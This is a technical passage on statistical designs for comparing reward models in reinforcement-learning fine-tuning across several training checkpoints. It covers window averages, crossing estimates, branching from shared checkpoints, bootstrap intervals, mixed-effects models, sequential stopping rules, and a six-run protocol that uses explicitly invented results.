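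## Comparison designs that use more than one checkpoint

A team that has trained several runs with each reward model still has to combine results from many checkpoints into one comparison. Most designs for this need extra evaluations but no extra training. The exception is branching, which starts new runs from saved checkpoints.

### The average over a fixed window

The simplest design averages each run's scores over a window of training, such as steps 300 to 400, and compares the averages for the two reward models. The researcher chooses the window before training begins. From the result, a developer can learn which reward model gives better policies around the point where training will probably stop. The design requires one evaluation per checkpoint in the window.

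The design fails if the order changes inside the window. In the two invented runs above, reward model A leads by 4, 6 and 5 points at steps 100, 200 and 300, then trails by 3 and 12 at steps 400 and 500. A window from step 200 to 400 gives A an average lead of 2.7 points, although B is ahead at step 400. A window from step 300 to 500 puts B ahead. A researcher who sees the curves before choosing the window can therefore get either answer.

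A narrower window of checkpoints mixes fewer stages of training but averages out less noise. Reporting results separately for each half of the window requires no extra evaluation and shows any large change within it.

### The whole curve and the crossing

Plotting the difference between the arms at every checkpoint shows how the lead changes during training. The researcher evaluates all runs at the same steps and draws an interval around the average difference at each one.

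To compare runs at equal KL divergence, the researcher interpolates each run's scores at a common set of KL values within the range that every run reached. Training programs that use a KL penalty already compute the divergence.

Plotting scores against step and against KL can even show crossings in opposite directions. If straight lines join the invented scores, A leads until about step 363 and B leads afterwards. The KL values for A and B overlap only between 6 and 13 nats. Within that range, B leads up to 11.7 nats, and A then leads by at most a quarter of a point.

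An estimated crossing needs an interval of its own. If the lead changes steadily,

standard error of the crossing step ≈ standard error of the lead / change in the lead per step.

Suppose the standard error of the lead is 1.37 points, as with five runs of ten checkpoints in the earlier worked example. If the lead falls by 2 points per 100 steps, the standard error of the crossing point is about 68 steps, and its 95% interval extends about 134 steps on either side. If the lead falls by only 0.5 points per 100 steps, the interval extends about 540 steps on either side, which is longer than an entire story-writing run.

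The approximation becomes unreliable when the rate of change is uncertain. A safer method is to list every step at which the 95% interval for the lead contains zero. If there is one true crossing, the list includes it 95% of the time. This requires no correction for the number of checkpoints, because the method fails only if the interval at the true crossing excludes zero. However, the list does not prove that a crossing exists. If the list includes the first or last checkpoint, the curves may never cross within the run.

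### Area under the curve

The area under a quality curve, divided by the length of training, is the average quality of a policy stopped at a random step. Computing it requires only the evaluations already made for the curve.

The result depends on where the curve begins and ends. Between steps 100 and 500, A averages 61.25 and B averages 60.25. If both policies kept their final quality for another 100 steps, B's average through step 600 would be 61.0 and A's would be 59.4. The result also depends on the horizontal axis. When the average is taken over KL instead of steps, B leads by 1.4 points across the shared range of 6 to 13 nats.

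The area also combines speed with final quality, so a reward model that trains a policy quickly to a mediocre level can have a larger area than one that trains a policy slowly to a high level.

### Selection on one prompt set and scoring on another

A developer who will keep one checkpoint from each run can choose it on one set of prompts and compare the chosen checkpoints on a second set. This removes the bias that comes from scoring checkpoints on the same prompts used to pick the highest scorer. The comparison tests the selection rule along with the reward model.

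A poor rule for selecting a checkpoint can do worse than keeping the last one. In Chang and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning runs, choosing the checkpoint that best predicted the text of reference answers gave a policy 0.70 points less accurate than keeping the last checkpoint (95% interval −1.37 to −0.09).

Scoring each arm by a different rule can decide the result. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found such a case with CURL and DER, two algorithms that learn to play Atari video games. CURL's published scores came from a procedure that involved taking a maximum, while the usual procedure evaluates the policy at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER with CURL's procedure, DER scored far above CURL, reversing the published order.

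### Paired runs

In a paired design, the researcher matches each run trained with reward model A to a run trained with reward model B that has the same starting policy, random seed, prompt order and test prompts, then analyses the differences within pairs. This takes no more compute than comparing the same number of unpaired runs.

Paired runs do not share all random variation, even before their policies start to diverge. Agarwal and colleagues note that GPU computations can vary even when the seed is fixed.

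Pairing can make differences harder to detect when there are few runs. With three pairs, a paired t-test requires a difference of 4.303 standard errors, while a test that treats the runs as two groups of three requires 2.776. The paired test detects smaller differences only if the correlation between paired runs is above about 0.56. A team that does not know the correlation can share seeds but plan to analyse the runs as two groups. If the correlation is positive, this makes the test somewhat too conservative, which is safer than one that is too lenient.

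If every run starts from the same policy, the result applies only to that policy. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model can differ between starting policies, so a team with several suitable policies could start each pair of runs from a different one.

### Branching from shared checkpoints

Branching tests which reward model trains better from a given point. The researcher saves an early, a middle and a late checkpoint from one run, called the trunk, and starts several short runs from each checkpoint with each reward model. All branches from a checkpoint start with the same policy, so any later difference comes from the reward models or from chance. The designs described so far compare policies that have already followed different paths.

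Suppose the trunk has 400 steps and the researcher trains three 50-step branches with each of two reward models from each of three checkpoints. The branches take 3 × 2 × 3 × 50 = 900 steps, so the whole experiment takes 1,300 steps. Three full runs with each reward model would take 2,400.

The reward model used to train the trunk affects the result. A trunk trained with A produces answers that exploit A's weaknesses, which is the same selection effect as when both reward models score shared answers. Adding a second trunk trained with B would show whether the conclusion depends on which reward model trained the trunk, and would bring the total to 2,600 steps.

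Kuramshin, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation*, used a similar design to compare ways of preparing a robot policy for reinforcement learning. They started with a model that controls robots using images and instructions, and adapted it to a new robot hand with five supervised fine-tuning recipes. For each combination of recipe and task, they took four checkpoints and ran reinforcement learning three times from each. A checkpoint's success before reinforcement learning did not predict its success afterwards, and on one of the two tasks the relationship was negative.

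The result of the comparison also depended on the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started. One recipe trained only the part of the model that generates movements, and another also trained its vision system. The two did equally well from early checkpoints, but the second recipe's performance collapsed from later ones. On a task that involved screwing in a light bulb, the first recipe reached 100% success from the step 8,000 checkpoint, while no other recipe exceeded 33%. An experiment that used only early checkpoints would not have shown this difference.

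Kuramshin and colleagues fine-tuned the model only once per recipe, so their repeated branches do not measure variation between trunks. The same limit applies to reward models. With R trunks and S branches per reward model from each, the variance of the measured advantage at a given stage of training is

σ_trunk²/R + 2σ_branch²/(R·S),

where σ_trunk is the standard deviation of the true advantage between trunks and σ_branch is the standard deviation between branches. More branches from a single trunk cannot reduce the first term.

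### Why branches may not predict full runs

A reward model that trains best from every saved checkpoint does not necessarily produce the best complete run. The later part of a complete run with reward model B continues training a policy already trained with B, whereas a branch from a late checkpoint may use B to train a policy previously trained with reward model A. Complete runs and branches therefore measure the same thing only in the first stretch of training.

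The best available evidence for caution comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) tested 64 combinations of two training settings for several algorithms. They divided training into four phases and, after each phase, restarted every combination from a checkpoint produced by the best combination so far. For two algorithms, GCIQL and QRL, they also trained every combination without interruption on one task, which was to steer a simulated robot through a maze.

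At the end of the first phase, the two procedures ranked the combinations almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 for GCIQL and 0.98 for QRL. The correlations then fell to about −0.2 for GCIQL and between 0.36 and 0.51 for QRL. The first phase contains no restart, so the early agreement shows that noise between repetitions was low, not that restarts are harmless. The later disagreement is therefore less likely to be noise.

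The best learning rates suggest a reason. GCIQL's stayed near 3 × 10⁻⁴ with uninterrupted training but fell to about 3 × 10⁻⁶ with restarts, roughly 100 times lower. Training this slowly would probably not produce a good policy from scratch, but it does little damage to a policy that is already good.

A reward model that barely changes the policy could do well in a short training branch started near the policy's peak, even if it could never have trained that policy. Researchers can check for this by including the unchanged checkpoint in the comparison and by making some branches longer.

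QRL worked with more settings than GCIQL both with and without restarts. With restarts, 91% of combinations reached at least 25% success using QRL, compared with 81% using GCIQL. Without restarts, the figures were 66% and 42%. The experiment used three seeds and compared training settings, not reward models. Its policies also did not generate their own training data. In online reinforcement learning they do, so branches and full runs could differ more.

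Branching is therefore best suited to deciding whether to switch reward models partway through a run. Choosing one reward model for an entire run still requires comparing full runs.

### Resampling whole runs

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating the analysis on resampled data. For two groups of runs, each repetition has three steps:

1. Draw runs at random with replacement within each arm, and keep all the checkpoints of each drawn run together. In a paired analysis, draw pairs.
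2. Draw test prompts with replacement, and use the same draw for every run and checkpoint.
3. Recalculate the entire result, including any choice of checkpoint.

After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. As in the permutation test, keeping a run's checkpoints together accounts for their correlation. Chang and colleagues similarly kept all the seeds of a configuration together in each of 20,000 resamples. They also averaged repeated splits of the questions before resampling instead of counting them as separate observations.

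This method is unreliable with very few runs. With three pairs, 1 in 27 resamples (3.7%) consists of the pair with the lowest difference drawn three times. The nominal 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so if only the pairs are resampled, it runs from the lowest pair's difference to the highest. For a symmetric distribution, that range contains the true average only 75% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues found the same problem by drawing small sets from 200 runs of one algorithm. Bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow, even though each run covered 26 games. They recommend reporting intervals instead of relying on significance tests. They also recommend calculating an interval for the difference between two arms, because the arms' separate intervals can overlap even when the arms clearly differ.

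Another recommended measure is the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores before averaging the rest. It is steadier than the median, but it can hide occasional failed runs, so researchers should also report the ordinary mean and the individual runs.

More cautious intervals need far more data. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an interval that assumes very little about the distribution of scores required as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference between two algorithms, while the bootstrap required 30. With three to five runs per arm, a t interval on the run averages is a workable compromise, although it assumes those averages are roughly normally distributed.

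### A model with a reward-by-step term

A mixed-effects model uses all the checkpoints to estimate whether the lead changes over training. It combines effects that are the same for every run in an arm with deviations specific to each run. A simple version is

score = β₀ + β₁z + β₂x + β₃zx + u + wx + error,

where z is 1 for reward model A and 0 for B, and x is the number of steps from the middle of training, in hundreds. The coefficient β₁ is A's lead in the middle of training, and β₃ is the change in that lead per 100 steps. Each run has its own offset u and its own slope w. The estimated crossing is at x = −β₁/β₃.

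The statistical model needs the run-specific slope w because omitting it produces too many false positives. Suppose each arm has three runs of ten checkpoints, each score has 1.8 points of independent noise, and the runs' slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2 points per checkpoint. If the reward models do not differ, a statistical model without w gives a significant β₃ about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Correlation between neighbouring checkpoints would raise this rate further.

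When every run has the same checkpoints, a simpler analysis gives nearly the same answer. The researcher fits a straight line to each run's scores and compares the two groups of slopes with a t-test. This also makes it obvious that six runs give the test only six data points, however many checkpoints each run has.

β₃ can be significant without a crossing, as when a lead shrinks from eight points to four. It can also be near zero despite a crossing if the lead rises and then falls.

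Quality rarely changes linearly across checkpoints, but only the difference between the arms has to be roughly linear. Replacing β₂x with a separate average for each checkpoint lets the model fit any curve the arms share. If the difference is not roughly linear, the researcher can compare early and late windows instead.

### Rules for adding runs

A team that doesn't know how many runs it needs can add them in batches, if it sets the stopping rule beforehand. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) provides such a rule for reinforcement learning. The researcher trains a batch of runs in each arm, then applies a permutation test that reassigns runs between arms only within the same batch. The researcher stops if the difference is large enough and otherwise adds another batch, up to a fixed maximum.

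Like the Bonferroni correction, the rule divides the 5% significance level by the maximum number of checks. With five runs per arm in each batch and up to six checks, the experiment can stop early only if a check gives a p-value of at most 0.83%. After the first batch, there are 252 ways to divide the ten runs into two groups of five, so the most extreme result has a p-value of 2/252, or 0.79%. The experiment can therefore stop at that point only if every run in one arm beats every run in the other.

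Mathieu and colleagues used up to 30 runs per algorithm to compare SAC with three other algorithms for controlling simulated robots. In one task, five runs of each were enough to distinguish SAC from PPO. In another, ten were enough to distinguish SAC from the other two algorithms, but 30 were not enough to distinguish it from PPO. Few researchers had previously used so many runs. Among 18 papers from a 2022 conference that used these simulated tasks, 11 used three to five runs and only three used more than ten.

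Mathieu and colleagues recommend planning for at least 30 runs per arm, although many experiments will stop sooner. They prove that their guarantee on the false alarm rate holds when the two arms have the same distribution of scores. For a claim about averages, the guarantee is only approximate and requires enough runs, so two reward models with equal averages but different spreads could trigger a false alarm.

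A smaller plan for expensive language-model training might use batches of three and at most two checks. The first check can't end the experiment because its smallest possible p-value is 10%, but the second can because there are then 400 possible assignments. A lead that triggers an early stop is likely to be an overestimate, because favourable noise makes stopping more likely.

### Comparing reward functions without a policy

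Some methods compare reward models without training a policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance between two reward functions, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It ignores differences that do not affect which policy is best, such as multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. For a reward model that scores finished answers, adding a constant to every score for one prompt is another such difference.

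In that setting, the method amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score and calculating the correlation ρ between the remaining scores of the two functions. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect disagreement. A researcher can calculate it between each reward model and a reference evaluator.

Gleave and colleagues argue that testing a reward function by training a policy can mislead, because training may fail when the reward function is right or succeed when it is wrong. For example, if a user prefers option A to B and B to C, but the reward function ranks them A, C, B, the policy still chooses A. The error appears only when A is unavailable and the policy chooses C instead of B.

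A small distance between two reward functions provably limits the loss from optimizing the wrong one. But this bound is proportional to K, the largest factor by which an optimal policy favours any outcome compared with the data used to calculate the distance. If those data are the starting policy's answers, K is at least the exponential of the optimal policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. At 6.9 nats, K is already at least about 1,000, which makes the bound nearly useless for a policy that has trained for long.

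*STARC* (2023) also objects that loss should be measured relative to the total reward available, and proves that EPIC gives no general limit on this relative loss. A large distance does not guarantee a large loss either. Gleave and colleagues point out that if actions have no effect on what happens, even completely different reward functions lead to no loss.

For a developer choosing a reward model, the larger omission is the course of training, because the theory concerns fully optimized policies and real runs stop earlier. The distance also ignores the scale of the scores, which removes the reward variance that Razin and colleagues connected to learning speed. Calculating the distance on answers from successive checkpoints would show whether agreement with the reference evaluator changes, but that is a scoring comparison and has the same limits.

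### A protocol for six runs

Consider a team that can afford six runs of 400 steps and wants one reward model for its next full run. It trains three runs with each reward model, because using some of the budget for branches would leave too few full runs. Before training, it writes down:

- the main window, steps 310 to 400, where it expects to stop, and a secondary window, steps 110 to 200
- the smallest lead that matters to it, here 2 points
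- the reference evaluator and 2,000 test prompts that nobody will use for tuning
- identical training settings for both arms, or an equal number of attempts at tuning them
- the main test, a comparison of two groups of three run averages with Welch's t-test

The team uses the same starting policy and the same three seeds in both arms. It evaluates every ten steps inside the windows, which gives ten checkpoints per window, and every 50 steps elsewhere. It records KL divergence and stores all answers so both reward models can score them later. The team does not stop any run early because its curve looks bad.

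Invented results might look like this, with each figure averaged over ten checkpoints:

| Seed | Early, A | Early, B | Late, A | Late, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 64.8 | 61.4 |
| 2 | 58.6 | 59.4 | 62.4 | 61.0 |
| 3 | 60.4 | 61.5 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| Average | 59.7 | 60.4 | 64.3 | 62.0 |

B leads early and A leads late with all three seeds, but these results don't establish a crossing. The planned test gives a 95% interval of −1.3 to +5.9 for A's late lead of 2.3 points, and −1.6 to +3.0 for B's early lead of 0.7 points. Treating the runs as pairs gives narrower intervals that still include zero. A bootstrap of the three pairs would give intervals of 1.4 to 3.4 for A's late lead and 0.2 to 1.1 for B's early lead, which would wrongly make the crossing look established.

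A gained 3.0 points on B between the two windows, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.5. This change is estimated more precisely than the lead in either window because each run's own offset cancels. The result shows that the choice of window matters, but not that the order reversed.

If the interval for the lead includes zero in a window, the team should report that the order in that window is not established. It can claim a crossing only if one window's interval is entirely above zero and the other's is entirely below. It should call the reward models practically equal only if the whole interval lies between −2 and +2 points, which is not the case here.

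This result will be common with six runs. If the noise is the same as in the earlier worked example, a lead must be about 6.6 points for three runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The intervals also apply only to the chosen test prompts, so the team should separately report the error from resampling prompts.

Along with the intervals, the team should publish all six run averages for each window and the full curves plotted against both steps and KL divergence. If it has to choose now, it can use A, which had the higher average in the window where it expects to stop, and describe this as a best guess. It can add runs after seeing these results only if it wrote down a rule for doing so before the first run.
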